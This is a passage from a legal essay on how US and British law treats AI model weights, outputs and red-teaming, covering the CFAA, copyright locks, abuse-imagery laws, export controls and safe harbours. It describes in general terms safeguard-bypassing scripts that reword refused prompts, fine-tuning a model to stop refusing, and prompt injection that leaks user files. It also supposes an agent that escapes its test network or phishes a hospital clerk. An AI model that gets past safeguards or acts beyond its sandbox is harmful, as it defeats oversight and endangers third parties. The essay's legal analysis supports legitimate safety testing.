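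Rozenshtein's view has two exceptions. First, a restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it prevented them from using a model at all, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights. He thinks this would rarely happen, because most people use models through a company's servers. Second, if someone released weights to protest AI regulation, *O'Brien* would apply, and the government would probably win.

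#### A ban on releasing weights

A statute might forbid publishing the weights of any model that can guide a novice through making a listed pathogen. In the Third Circuit, a developer challenging it would first have to show that publishing the weights communicates ideas. Otherwise, the court would apply rational-basis review and uphold the statute. If the developer made that showing, the state would cite *Corley* and argue that its concern is only what the weights enable a computer to do.

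The outcome under intermediate scrutiny would then depend on how the legislature drafted the ban. The state could argue that a developer cannot recall weights once strangers have copied them, and that users can remove the safeguards from their own copies. Those facts support a ban limited to dangerous models, but not a ban on publishing all weights, which would also cover a student's model with very little capability. Under Paradis's theory, the state would face strict scrutiny and would have to explain why supervised access was not enough. He points out that the government can survive such review in national security cases, as it did in *Humanitarian Law Project*.

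*Corley* does not fit perfectly, however. Corley's program unlocked a disc, which nobody considers speech, whereas the danger from a language model comes from the explanations it writes. If those explanations are protected speech, a state that bans the weights to prevent them cannot so easily claim that its purpose is unrelated to expression.

### Whose speech is a model's answer?

Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that a model's outputs are not the protected speech of the developer, the user or the model itself. The developer built a system that can produce almost any sentence, including many on subjects its engineers know nothing about, so the outputs are no more its speech than a child's remarks are her parents'. A user who asks a question does not utter the answer. The model has no constitutional rights. A company's speech rights derive from those of the people behind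 it, so it cannot claim an output that none of them said.

Salib would still give outputs two weaker forms of protection. When an output is useful for composing speech, a court should treat the model as a tool, like a loudspeaker, and apply intermediate scrutiny. When someone just wants to read the output, the court should protect a listener's interest in hearing an unprotected speaker. Salib bases this second protection on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American academics had invited a Belgian Marxist to speak and the government refused to let him in. The Marxist had no First Amendment rights abroad, the academics only wanted to hear him, and the Court accepted a "legitimate and bona fide" reason for keeping him out.

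Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, written for the think tank TechFreedom, starts from the reader's rights instead. The Supreme Court has repeatedly recognised a right to receive information, and in his view it makes no difference whether the information comes from a pamphleteer or a machine. He relies partly on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court held that the law limited the addressee's rights.

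These two precedents are central to the disagreement about listeners. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, reads *Kleindienst* as a case about immigration, where courts usually defer to the government. Salib answers that *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945) was also an immigration case, yet the Court strongly protected a foreign union organiser who was already in the United States and so had rights of his own. Salib also cites *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), in which the Court allowed California to stop journalists from choosing which prisoners to interview. He reads *Lamont* as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves.

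Barthold has the stronger argument. *Bridges* shows that a speaker's rights make a difference, but not how much protection a listener has in ordinary life. *Pell* is a prison case, and prisons are another setting where judges defer to officials. *Lamont* rests on the addressee's rights, even though the propaganda came from abroad. But people wrote that propaganda, and people made the pamphlets, books and films in Barthold's other cases. He is extending a principle to new facts, which the Supreme Court has not yet done.

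Barthold's second argument is that a developer makes editorial choices like those protected in *Moody* when it selects training data, sets the model's objectives and decides what the model will refuse to discuss. The part of *Moody* he relies on was guidance to lower courts, because the justices sent the cases back without a final ruling. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves editorial decisions to a language model.

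Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, took up that question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother had sued the company after her teenage son talked with one of its chatbots and then killed himself. Conway refused to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds, writing that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. Barthold thinks her demand for a human choice behind the output is unworkable, because Jackson Pollock did not choose where every drop of paint would land and a librarian does not know every opinion on the shelves.

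Developers have a good claim against a law that dictates a model's politics, and even the joint article in Lawfare concedes that a state could not forbid AI systems from criticising the government. Their claim is weak for outputs they tried to prevent. If a company trains its model to refuse questions about growing pathogens and a user gets an answer anyway, the company cannot plausibly call that answer its editorial judgement.

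If a court treats outputs as speech, a rule against producing instructions for a biological weapon would be content-based under *Humanitarian Law Project*, because it would depend on what the words convey. The state could still argue that the instructions belong to a category of speech that it may restrict. Paradis thinks existing doctrine would support a law that stopped AI systems from producing instructions for making illegal drugs, although he would give the models themselves strong protection.

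#### The person at the keyboard

If a red-teamer copies a model's answer into her paper, the paper is her speech, regardless of who or what produced the answer. Under Salib's theory, a state might therefore be able to require a developer to block certain answers, but the theory alone would not let the state stop a researcher from reporting that the developer failed to block them.

Typing the prompt is harder to classify. The researcher writes it in English, and another person could read it, but she is addressing a machine. The *Corley* judges held that commands to a computer are not speech, and Krause listed communication from a human to a machine as relevant to First Amendment coverage. A government lawyer could argue that a prompt is just the newest way of operating a computer. The researcher's best answer is that she is collecting information, as the people in *Western Watersheds* were.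 If Barthold is right about listeners, she also has a right to read the model's output.

#### Rules about what a model can do

In 2026 xAI, the company behind the Grok models, challenged Minnesota's law on nudification, the use of AI to turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The case tests rules aimed at a model's abilities, which can apply to a developer before anyone has made a forbidden image. A state can compare such a rule to the ban in *Corley*, since it regulates what software does to a photograph. A developer can reply that the software makes pictures, and that the rule applies only because of what they show. The same arguments would arise over a rule that a model must be unable to explain how to culture a virus. The interests differ, because a fake nude injures an identifiable person as soon as someone circulates it, while instructions for culturing a virus cause harm only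 if a reader later uses them.

### A cap or licence on training runs

A legislature might try to act before a dangerous model exists by requiring a licence to train any model above a certain amount of computing power. Training uses chips and electricity, and limiting either regulates speech no more than a fire code does. But a limit on language models alone would single out developers of systems that produce text, so a developer could cite *Minneapolis Star*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink used by newspapers.

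Paradis would apply strict scrutiny. He compares a limit on a model's size to a limit on the resolution of an image or the tone of a piece of music. *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989) suggests a milder test. New York required performers at a Central Park bandshell to use the city's sound equipment and technician. The Supreme Court accepted that music is protected expression but upheld the rule under something close to intermediate scrutiny, because the city wanted to control noise regardless of what anyone played. A cap on computing power likewise leaves developers free to choose their training data, which is the choice Paradis values most.

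A licensing requirement may also be a prior restraint. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Court struck down an ordinance that gave a mayor almost unlimited discretion over permits for newspaper racks. Challengers can attack such a scheme as a whole if it is closely enough connected to expression, and the *Bernstein* majority found that connection in the export licences. If a court found the same connection in AI training, it would be suspicious of a statute that let an official refuse a licence for any reason. The state could more easily defend a statute that had written safety conditions and a deadline for each decision.

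The government could probably make red-teaming one of those conditions. The Lawfare article imagines a rule under which experts try to make a model design a biological weapon, and if they succeed, the developer must add controls or shelve the model. The article considers this rule constitutional even if no developer could pass the test, and compares it to a fire ban that happens to stop a protest. It treats the rule as objectionable if officials reject safety certificates without reading them or, to keep models off the market, set standards they know nobody can meet.

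### Testing scripts and deliberately dangerous models

The team in the running example might publish the program it used to test the commercial model. The program contains a hundred questions in plain English, code that sends them and rewords any the model refuses, and code that scores the answers. Under *Junger*, the source code is speech. In the Third Circuit, the team would have to describe how the code is used, and could say that other researchers read it to check the method and repeat the test. Similar evidence persuaded the *Bernstein* majority.

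The level of scrutiny would then depend on which part of the file the state objects to. If it objects to the automatic rewording because a stranger could run it to get past a model's safeguards, the script resembles Corley's program, and intermediate scrutiny would apply. If it objects to the questions because a reader might learn virology from them, it is objecting to ordinary text, which doesn't become functional code just because it is included in a program. A careful team could publish the questions and scoring code but keep the rewording code private. A carefully drafted statute would restrict only rewording code that can get past a model's safeguards.

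Other teams go further and build a dangerous model on purpose. An ordinary test may understate the risk, because a determined attacker could retrain a model to stop refusing. So they *fine-tune* a copy, training it further on a small set of chosen examples until it answers everything it can, and then measure how much it helps. The score estimates the worst that could happen if someone stole the weights or the developer released them.

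The team has little claim to distribute that copy. The copy is meant to do what the state fears, and other researchers can learn the result from a table. Paradis's theory would formally cover the copy, since people chose the examples, but a state could meet even strict scrutiny more easily here than for an ordinary model. The state could also require the team to keep the copy on an isolated computer and delete it after the test. This requirement concerns the object rather than what people may know, because a thief could misuse the copy even if the team published nothing.

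A ban on building the copy at all would be harder to defend, though most courts would probably uphold it on the ground that fine-tuning is a technical process that communicates nothing. Ram's test would require a judge to ask why the state wanted the ban. If officials feared theft, isolating and deleting the copy would deal with most of the danger. If they feared what the score would reveal, they would be trying to keep the public from learning how dangerous a commercial product is.

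## Red-teaming: computer access, copyright locks and illegal images

Unlike a team that fine-tunes its own copy of a model, most outside red-teamers test a system that runs on the developer's machines, through an account the developer can close. Three kinds of law can stop them. Computer-crime law limits who may access a system, copyright law forbids bypassing certain technical locks, and criminal law forbids certain images, almost regardless of why someone made them. Courts treat the first two mainly as rules about conduct. The image laws restrict expression, but mostly expression that the First Amendment does not protect.

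### Breaking a developer's terms

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking. It makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. The victim can also sue if the intrusion cost it at least $5,000 in a year.

AI developers' terms commonly forbid users to get round a model's safeguards. If breaking those terms meant exceeding authorised access under the CFAA, a red-teamer could face prison for typing prompts. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) made that reading much harder to defend. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had not broken the CFAA. It held that a person exceeds authorised access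 by entering files, folders or databases that are closed to him, not by misusing those that are open to him. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry and warned that the government's reading would criminalise employees for reading the news on an office computer.

A red-teamer who uses a valid account to ask a model forbidden questions has probably not entered any part of the system that is closed to her. The model's refusal to answer is not much like a barrier to access. If she rewords the question and the model then explains how to grow a virus, she still has not opened a file that was off limits to her. Tricking an AI assistant into showing her another customer's messages would be different, because those messages are closed to her whether she uses a stolen password or a cleverly worded prompt.

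The Court left open whether a gate must be technical, such as a password, or can be a line in a contract. The risk therefore falls mainly on researchers whose accounts have been suspended. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court for the western states held that breaking a site's terms does not violate the CFAA by itself. But it held that the defendant did violate the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after the company sent it a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block it. A researcher who opens a new account under another name after the developer has told her to stop is in a similar position.

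None of this raises much of a First Amendment question, because the CFAA works like trespass law. It applies to thieves and safety researchers alike, whatever they plan to write. The intruder must obtain information, but almost anyone who opens a file does that, so the requirement does not single out researchers as Wyoming's data-collection law did.

#### The *Sandvig* case

Some researchers have nevertheless argued that the First Amendment limits the CFAA. In 2016 four academics, including Christian Sandvig, and a media company sued the government. They wanted to test whether job and housing websites discriminate, much as civil-rights groups send matched pairs of black and white testers to rent the same flat. They needed to create fictitious profiles and collect data automatically, which many sites forbid.

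Judge John Bates, of the federal trial court in Washington, ruled twice.

- **2018, *Sandvig v. Sessions*.** Bates read the CFAA narrowly and found that most of the plans, including automated collection, would not break it. Two of the researchers planned to create fictitious accounts on job sites, which he thought might. He let them pursue a First Amendment claim because it was plausible, but he did not decide that the Constitution protected their research.
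- **2020, *Sandvig v. Barr*.** Bates concluded that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the CFAA at all. Otherwise, he reasoned, every website owner could in effect write criminal law. As the researchers no longer risked prosecution, he dismissed the case as moot.

The researchers could go ahead, but the case set no constitutional precedent. Nobody knows whether the First Amendment would protect a similar audit if a clearer statute banned it, or if a site had personally excluded the researcher. The ruling helps researchers more when they test a chatbot that accepts almost any customer, as the job sites did, than when they test a model that the developer offers only to vetted partners. It also does not stop a developer from suing for breach of contract.

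#### The Justice Department's policy

In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability". They must do so in a way designed to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. The department also wrote that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites is not enough to justify a charge, and this is close to what the plaintiffs in *Sandvig* planned to do.

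The policy covers some AI testing. A researcher who shows that a hidden instruction on a web page can make an AI assistant leak its user's files has found a security vulnerability in the ordinary sense. It is less clear whether a model has a "security flaw" if it gives biased advice about loans or explains how to grow a virus. The 2022 text does not mention AI, and the department does not appear to have amended it to clarify this. In 2024 the department's computer-crime section supported a copyright exemption for good-faith research into harmful AI outputs, but that was advice about another statute.

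Newser summarises an opinion article in which Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who studies technology law, compares AI testers today to security researchers before 2022. She notes that the department protected security researchers only after major Russian hacks. Even if the policy clearly covered all red-teaming, it would offer weak protection, because it does not bind state prosecutors or private companies, a defendant cannot enforce it in court, and the department can withdraw it.

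### Bypassing a copyright lock

Section 1201 of the copyright statute, which Congress added in 1998, forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also forbids supplying tools for doing so. Corley violated that second ban by posting a program that decrypts DVDs. Section 1201 might also apply to a red-teamer who decrypts a phone app to study the model inside it.

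The main constitutional challenge to section 1201 came from Matthew Green, a computer science professor, and Andrew Huang, an inventor. Green wanted to write a book about security research. Huang wanted to sell a device called NeTVCR, whose code could bypass the copy protection on digital video. He also wanted to publish the code to "communicate to others how the technology works", according to the 2022 opinion on FindLaw. Both said the section stifled *fair use*, the limited copying that copyright law allows for purposes such as criticism and teaching.

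In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the denial of a preliminary injunction, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Matthew Green v. DOJ* (2022). The trial judge had thought the statute unlikely to apply to Green's book because it was meant for education, according to an extract on The Volokh Conspiracy. Huang's code was a closer question. The appeals court accepted for the purposes of the case that code is speech, but it found that section 1201 applies to code because the code opens a lock, whatever ideas it expresses. The court therefore treated the rule as content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny, which the government's interest in preventing piracy was probably enough to satisfy.

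Two years later the court rejected the challenge to the statute as a whole. On appeal, EFF (2024), the digital-rights group that had also represented Bernstein, argued that section 1201(a) burdens expressive conduct. IP Update reports that the court found the provisions primarily target conduct. People bypass locks for many reasons, and most of them, such as watching a film without paying, involve no expression. The court also reasoned that a right to make fair use of a work does not include a right to bypass the lock on it. For example, a critic's right to quote from a rare book does not let her break into a library to read it.

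The plaintiffs had also called the statute a prior restraint. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from the ban on bypassing locks, so they argued that a fair user had to ask an official for permission to speak. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument too in *Matthew Green v. DOJ* (2024). That seems right for most of the people the statute covers, but less so for researchers whose whole method is to open a locked system and describe what is inside. Because the decision concerned only a facial challenge, a researcher with a specific project could still bring an as-applied claim. She would probably face intermediate scrutiny, as Huang did.

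#### The request for an AI exemption

Some researchers instead requested an exemption in the rulemaking that ended in October 2024. They wanted to bypass locks on generative AI systems to study bias and other harmful outputs. The Register of Copyrights, who advises the Librarian of Congress, recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian refused it.

The Register accepted that the research was important, but the obstacles researchers described were mostly suspended accounts, usage limits and terms of service. She concluded that these came from companies' control over their own platforms, so an exemption from section 1201 would not remove them. Despite the refusal, her reasoning helps testers, because it implies that someone who merely words a question cleverly is usually not bypassing a copyright lock.

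A later case supports the same conclusion. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed a section 1201 claim that the publisher Ziff Davis had brought against OpenAI over *robots.txt*, a file in which a website's owner asks automated programs not to copy the site. The judge compared the file to a keep-off-the-grass sign, which does not control access to the lawn. A developer's written request that users leave its safeguards alone looks more like that sign than like encryption.

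Researchers still have an older exemption for good-faith security research, but it suits AI models badly. It covers work on a device the researcher lawfully acquired, or on someone else's computer with the owner's permission. A red-teamer can therefore bypass a lock on her own phone, but she needs the developer's consent to bypass one on its servers. The exemption also doesn't cover supplying tools, so she may be allowed to bypass a lock but not to share the program she used. The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027.

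### Images that are illegal to make or keep

If a red-teamer gets a model to explain how to grow a virus, the answer is dangerous, but no general federal law makes it a crime simply to keep it. If she asks an image model for child sexual abuse imagery, however, she may commit a crime as soon as the model produces it.

#### Real children and invented ones

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may ban the sale of obscene films but may not punish someone for merely having them at home.

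The Court then treated images of real children as a separate and worse category. *New York v. Ferber* (1982) let states ban their production and distribution even when they are not obscene, because the images permanently record the abuse, their circulation adds to the harm, and sales give abusers a reason to make more. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) let states ban possession at home too. The Court reasoned that Ohio was trying to destroy a market that exploits children, whereas Georgia had tried to control what Stanley thought.

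These reasons all depend on a real child. In 1996 Congress banned computer-generated images that only appeared to show one, and the Court struck that ban down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Nobody is abused in making such an image. The government argued that the images could still encourage abuse, but the Court found only a remote connection. The government also worried that defendants would pass off real photographs as computer-generated. The Court answered that the government may not ban lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech.

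That ruling did not cover two kinds of artificial image. The Court did not consider "morphed" pictures, which alter innocent photographs of real children. It also did not rule on obscene images, because the 1996 ban had not been limited to obscenity. Congress therefore passed a new law in 2003 that was limited to obscene images of minors and applies even if "the minor depicted" does not exist.

#### *United States v. Anderegg*

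In August 2026, a federal appeals court applied the 2003 law to AI-made images. Prosecutors alleged that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, used the image model Stable Diffusion to make hundreds of sexual images of young children and sent some to a minor on Instagram. The government conceded that none of the images in the charges showed an actual child. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Lee (2026) wrote for a unanimous court that prosecutors could not charge Anderegg with having the images at home.

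The court reached this result by combining *Stanley* with *Free Speech Coalition*. *Stanley* protects obscene material at home unless there is a compelling reason not to, and the government offered four: abusers might use the images to groom children, the images might make abuse seem normal, banning them would shrink the market for real abuse imagery, and real images were becoming hard to tell apart from artificial ones. The Supreme Court had rejected each argument in *Free Speech Coalition* in 2002, and the judges thought they had to follow that decision despite some "misgivings". They noted that better evidence of a link between artificial images and abuse might change the answer, but the government had largely repeated its 2002 arguments.

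Anderegg still faces charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor. Lee and one colleague asked the Supreme Court for guidance in a separate opinion, reprinted in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). They noted that researchers had found hundreds of real abuse images in a major dataset used to train image models. If developers of such models create a demand for real images, the reasoning in *Osborne* may apply after all. Two weeks after the ruling, Lyons (2026) argued in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, that the production of AI-made images at scale is reason to reconsider the rationale of the 2002 decision.

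Other trial judges may disagree with the outcome in *Anderegg*. A jury convicted an Ohio man, Cody Prater, of receiving and possessing both AI-generated and real images, according to the Justice Department's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses*. The judge had refused to dismiss the charges on First Amendment grounds.

#### Why the ruling does little for testers

*Anderegg* protects a private person at home. A red-teamer usually works in an office, keeps results on her employer's servers and shares them with colleagues who need to fix the model. *Stanley* covers none of that. She also produces the images deliberately. The production charge against Anderegg survived, and production carries at least five years in prison under the 2003 law.

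Material with serious scientific value is not obscene, and a researcher could argue that her images have such value. But the jury might look at the image instead of the study, and few researchers would want to take that risk. If the image shows a real child, scientific value is no defence, because *Ferber* does not require obscenity. She may be unable to tell whether the child is real, since a model trained on real photographs could reproduce a recognisable face without warning.

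Federal law offers a narrow defence to a possession charge for someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. That might protect a user who came across an image by accident, but it fits red-teaming poorly, because a useful test involves submitting the same prompt many times and keeping the results. Even if the model refuses, the tester is not entirely safe, because a prosecutor might treat the request as an attempt to commit the offence.

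State laws on illegal images create similar risks. Stanford CIS (2025), a centre on internet law, explains that these laws mostly apply to the person who makes or shares an image, not to the provider of the AI tool. They could therefore apply to a red-teamer who generates such an image during a test.

So developers often test indirectly, without producing an illegal image. They can check whether a model refuses requests, or test separately for the abilities it would have to combine to make one. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*, an industry guide, recommends testing that reflects how offenders behave "while remaining within applicable legal boundaries". Those aims can conflict. In Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Pfefferkorn says that red-teamers work "with one hand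 tied behind their backs", while offenders do not.

### Defences for testers in Britain and the United States

Britain has chosen to authorise testers in advance. In November 2025, Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, introduced amendments in the House of Lords to give authorised people a defence when they test technology for illegal imagery (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The defence also covers extreme pornography and intimate images shared without consent (Hanson, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, 2025). The Crime and Policing Bill became law on 29 April 2026.

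The same law, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), makes testing legally riskier for anyone without authorisation. It will be a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning any thing, including a program, electronic information or a service, that is made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. A general image model would probably fall outside that definition, but a team that retrained a copy to see the worst it could do would have adapted it for the forbidden purpose.

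A separate defence covers anyone who can prove that she acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. It is not limited to officials, so an independent researcher might rely on it, but only after prosecutors had charged her. With authorisation, she would know before starting that her work was permitted. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes authorisation as a power for a minister to let relevant organisations hold image-generators for purposes such as testing what models can do.

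That power depends on further regulations and on the conditions ministers attach. The government also left open the option of fining authorised testers who break safety conditions. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that only some parts of the Act took effect in June 2026. The image-generator offence was not yet in force in late August. The scheme is promising for British testers, but Parliament's vote alone did not permit anyone to begin testing.

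The United States has no equivalent federal defence. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing abuse imagery, but Tech Policy Press notes that this exemption does not protect testers from federal prosecution.

A Senate bill from John Cornyn and Andy Kim would encourage developers to screen training data for abuse images and report them, and would protect companies that follow its guidelines in good faith, according to Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse*. Screening the data is worthwhile, but it does not show what the finished model can produce, because a model can combine what it learned about children with what it learned about adult pornography even if its training data contained no abuse images. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks states to create a good-faith safe harbour for prevention work and to clarify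 when an attempt is a crime. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to write a narrow safe harbour for testers.

Congress could create such an exemption without changing anyone's First Amendment rights. The Constitution permits the government to ban most of these images but does not require a ban in every setting. The practical objection is that an offender could claim to be a researcher and use a loosely written exemption as a defence. That risk is a good reason to require registration, secure storage and prompt deletion, but a weaker reason to leave developers unsure whether their own safety staff are committing crimes.

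### What a tester asks and what an agent does

So far, the worst result of a test has been words or an image. But an *AI agent*, which carries out tasks through tools such as a browser or a bank account, can change something in the world while the researcher is still observing it.

In a 2026 essay, FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, applies *O'Brien*, the draft-card case, to such systems. It argues that courts should look at the task a person delegates, not how independently the AI carries it out. In one example, a user asks an AI system to suggest an argument against a bill, then to draft a letter to her senator, then to send it, and finally to handle the whole campaign by itself. The system gets more freedom at each step, but it is still communicating a political message. In another, a user asks for a route to Philadelphia, then for directions, then for the car to drive there.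 The first two requests produce information, but the last has the system operate a vehicle. A speed limit for that car would not be a speech rule just because the car exchanges messages with maps and sensors.

This is more useful than a rule that treats all agents as conduct, which would strip protection from the user who lets one write to her senator. It also separates two things a red-teamer might do with an agent:

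- She asks it how it would break into a hospital's computers. It produces an explanation, and a ban on asking would have to be justified by what she or her readers might learn.
- She connects it to the internet and tells it to break in. If it succeeds, it has entered a real system. The hospital suffers the same harm whether she was studying the agent or stealing records.

The CFAA can apply to the second test even if the agent's developer agreed to the test, because a developer cannot consent on behalf of a hospital. The Justice Department's policy would help little, since it requires researchers to design their work to avoid harm. The tester's intention would matter more. If she built a closed practice network and the agent unexpectedly escaped, prosecutors would struggle to show that she meant to enter anyone else's computer, though the hospital might still sue her for negligence.

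FIRE's approach gets harder to apply when the agent does harm by writing. Suppose an agent emails a real hospital clerk, pretends to be from the IT department and asks for her password. The agent only communicates, as it did with the senator, but its message is the means of breaking in, so a court could treat it as part of a separate crime under *Giboney*, the case about the ice pedlars' picket. If the clerk is an actor who agreed to take part and the password opens nothing, the message isn't part of a separate crime.

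If a tester has an AI agent try to get into a hospital's computers, she might describe the task as a safety measurement, while a prosecutor might call it an illegal intrusion. *O'Brien* suggests that a court would choose between these descriptions by asking what harm the law prevents. A hospital needs protection from intruders whatever they hope to learn, so the state could require testers to keep agents away from other people's systems. It would have much more trouble justifying a ban on running the same agent in a closed network of dummy machines, where it can't harm anyone outside.

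### Safe harbours

A *safe harbour* is a promise or a law that protects people who meet stated conditions. It can protect testers without a constitutional ruling, because many barriers to red-teaming exist only because a company or an official chooses to enforce them.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024) asked AI developers to make a legal commitment not to sue researchers who test in good faith and report what they find responsibly, and a technical commitment not to suspend their accounts. Because a developer might use its power to approve testers to keep out its critics, they suggested letting universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies, or giving suspended researchers an independent appeal. In 2025 Longpre and a larger group also proposed standard reports of AI flaws and a centre to pass them to every affected developer,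 since one trick may work on several companies' models.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants Congress to act as well. It proposes rewards for people who find harmful flaws in AI systems, a channel for reporting those flaws, and legal protection for the researchers.

These measures would each remove a different obstacle:

| Change | What it would remove | What would remain |
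|---|---|---|
| A developer authorises testing and promises not to sue | Most CFAA and contract risk on that developer's own system | Image laws, and claims by outsiders whom an agent harms |
| A developer promises not to suspend testers | Losing access halfway through a study | Any criminal liability |
| The Justice Department extends its policy to harmful outputs | Most risk of federal hacking charges | State charges, private lawsuits and a change of policy |
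| The Librarian of Congress grants an AI exemption | Liability for bypassing a copyright lock | Liability for supplying tools |
| Congress creates a defence for image testing | Federal charges against testers who meet its conditions | State charges, unless Congress overrides those laws |

The CFAA punishes access *without authorization*, so a developer that grants permission removes an element of the crime rather than just promising to overlook it. That permission would take away most of the legal risk for the team in the running example, which only puts questions about pathogens to a commercial model. It would not help a team testing for abuse imagery, because nobody can authorise someone else to break the laws against such imagery.

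Developers reasonably object that a thief who gets past a safeguard can say afterwards that he was doing research, and that a company may hesitate to cut off his access if it has promised to leave researchers alone. Requiring testers to identify themselves beforehand would solve most of that problem, but it would discourage people who want to test a product without warning its maker.

Security researchers often give a company time to fix a flaw before they describe it in public, and a safe harbour could reasonably require a fixed delay before publication. A developer that demanded a veto over the paper could use the safe harbour to stop testers from publishing, and the First Amendment would not prevent a private company from offering those terms. If Congress gave an official the same veto by statute, testers could challenge it for the reasons that persuaded the judge in the Stanford case.

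## Export controls on sharing technical information

A developer's permission can protect a tester who probes its model, but it does not let her share the results freely. If she explains them to a Canadian colleague in the same office, American law may treat the conversation as an export to Canada, and she would need a licence to share some kinds of information.

Export law covers conversation because know-how can be as useful as equipment. A ban on selling missiles abroad would achieve little if the manufacturer could send a foreign buyer the blueprints. Congress therefore lets officials control both certain items and the information needed to make them. An engineer can also pass on that information by explaining it to a visitor who later goes home, so the rules also apply to sharing it with foreigners inside the United States.

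### Two sets of rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover goods and information with both civilian and military uses. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains how both apply to biology. The EAR control proprietary information about producing pathogens such as Nipah virus, or toxins such as ricin. The ITAR control biological agents designed or modified for military purposes, along with related technical data.

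Both regimes cover only part of what scientists know about pathogens. Under the EAR, "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and many controls apply only to information responsible for the properties that put the item on the control list. The rules would not normally cover a lecture on how viruses enter cells, but they might cover an unpublished method for growing more of a listed virus.

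A person *releases* technology by exchanging it with a foreigner in speech or writing, or by letting the foreigner inspect something that reveals it. Explaining an incubator's settings to a foreign visitor over lunch could be a release, but walking him past the closed incubator is not, because that reveals nothing. A release inside the United States is a *deemed export* to the recipient's country. Permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose, so the team in the running example exports nothing by talking to its foreign colleague if he has a green card.

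The regimes differ in several ways that matter to a research team:

| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Which country a deemed export goes to | The listener's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency | Every country where the listener has held citizenship or holds permanent residency |
| Sharing biological information with allies | Often needs no licence for the 43 members of the Australia Group, which works against chemical and biological proliferation | Needs authorisation for almost any foreign person, including Canadians, Britons and Australians |
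| Who can use the exclusion for fundamental research | Universities and companies, if the researchers are free to publish | Accredited American universities and colleges |

A deliberate violation of either regime can bring up to 20 years in prison. The government can impose civil penalties without proving that the exporter meant to break the rules.

### What researchers may share freely

Both regimes exclude information that is already public. Under the EAR, information counts as published once people can obtain it and are free to share it, for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. An author may also send an unpublished manuscript to a foreign journal editor if she intends to publish it. The ITAR's exclusion is narrower because only the channels it lists qualify.

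The exclusion for *fundamental research* grew out of a Cold War dispute. Reagan administration officials feared that the Soviet Union was collecting American technology from open science. In 1982, authors withdrew about a hundred papers from an engineering conference in San Diego after the Pentagon objected. A National Academy of Sciences panel reported that year that open university research accounted for very little of the American technology that reached the Soviet Union.

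President Reagan largely accepted that view in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which he signed on 21 September 1985. He defined fundamental research as basic and applied work in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. Agencies were to classify the results of federally funded fundamental research if national security required control over them, and otherwise leave them unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible".

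For a researcher, one advantage of classification over a vague duty of caution is that an official has to decide that something is secret and tell her so. The Bush administration reaffirmed the directive in November 2001, weeks after the anthrax letters. But the directive allows restrictions under "applicable U.S. statutes", which include the export statutes. A researcher also cannot sue to enforce it, because it is a presidential policy.

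Export regulations give the policy legal force, with conditions. To qualify for the EAR's fundamental research exclusion, researchers must be free to publish their results. They may let a sponsor check a draft for patentable inventions, but they generally lose the exclusion if they accept a restriction on publication for proprietary or national-security reasons. The exclusion covers what the research produces, but not everything researchers use to do it. A professor who gives a foreign student a company's confidential production manual cannot rely on the exclusion just because the student will publish the results.

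Accepting a publication clause like the one Stanford refused could therefore delay a university's papers, and might also require it to check the nationality of every student in the laboratory. The safety plans in the July 2026 grant policy could cause the same problem if an agency used one to restrict publication.

### What courts have decided

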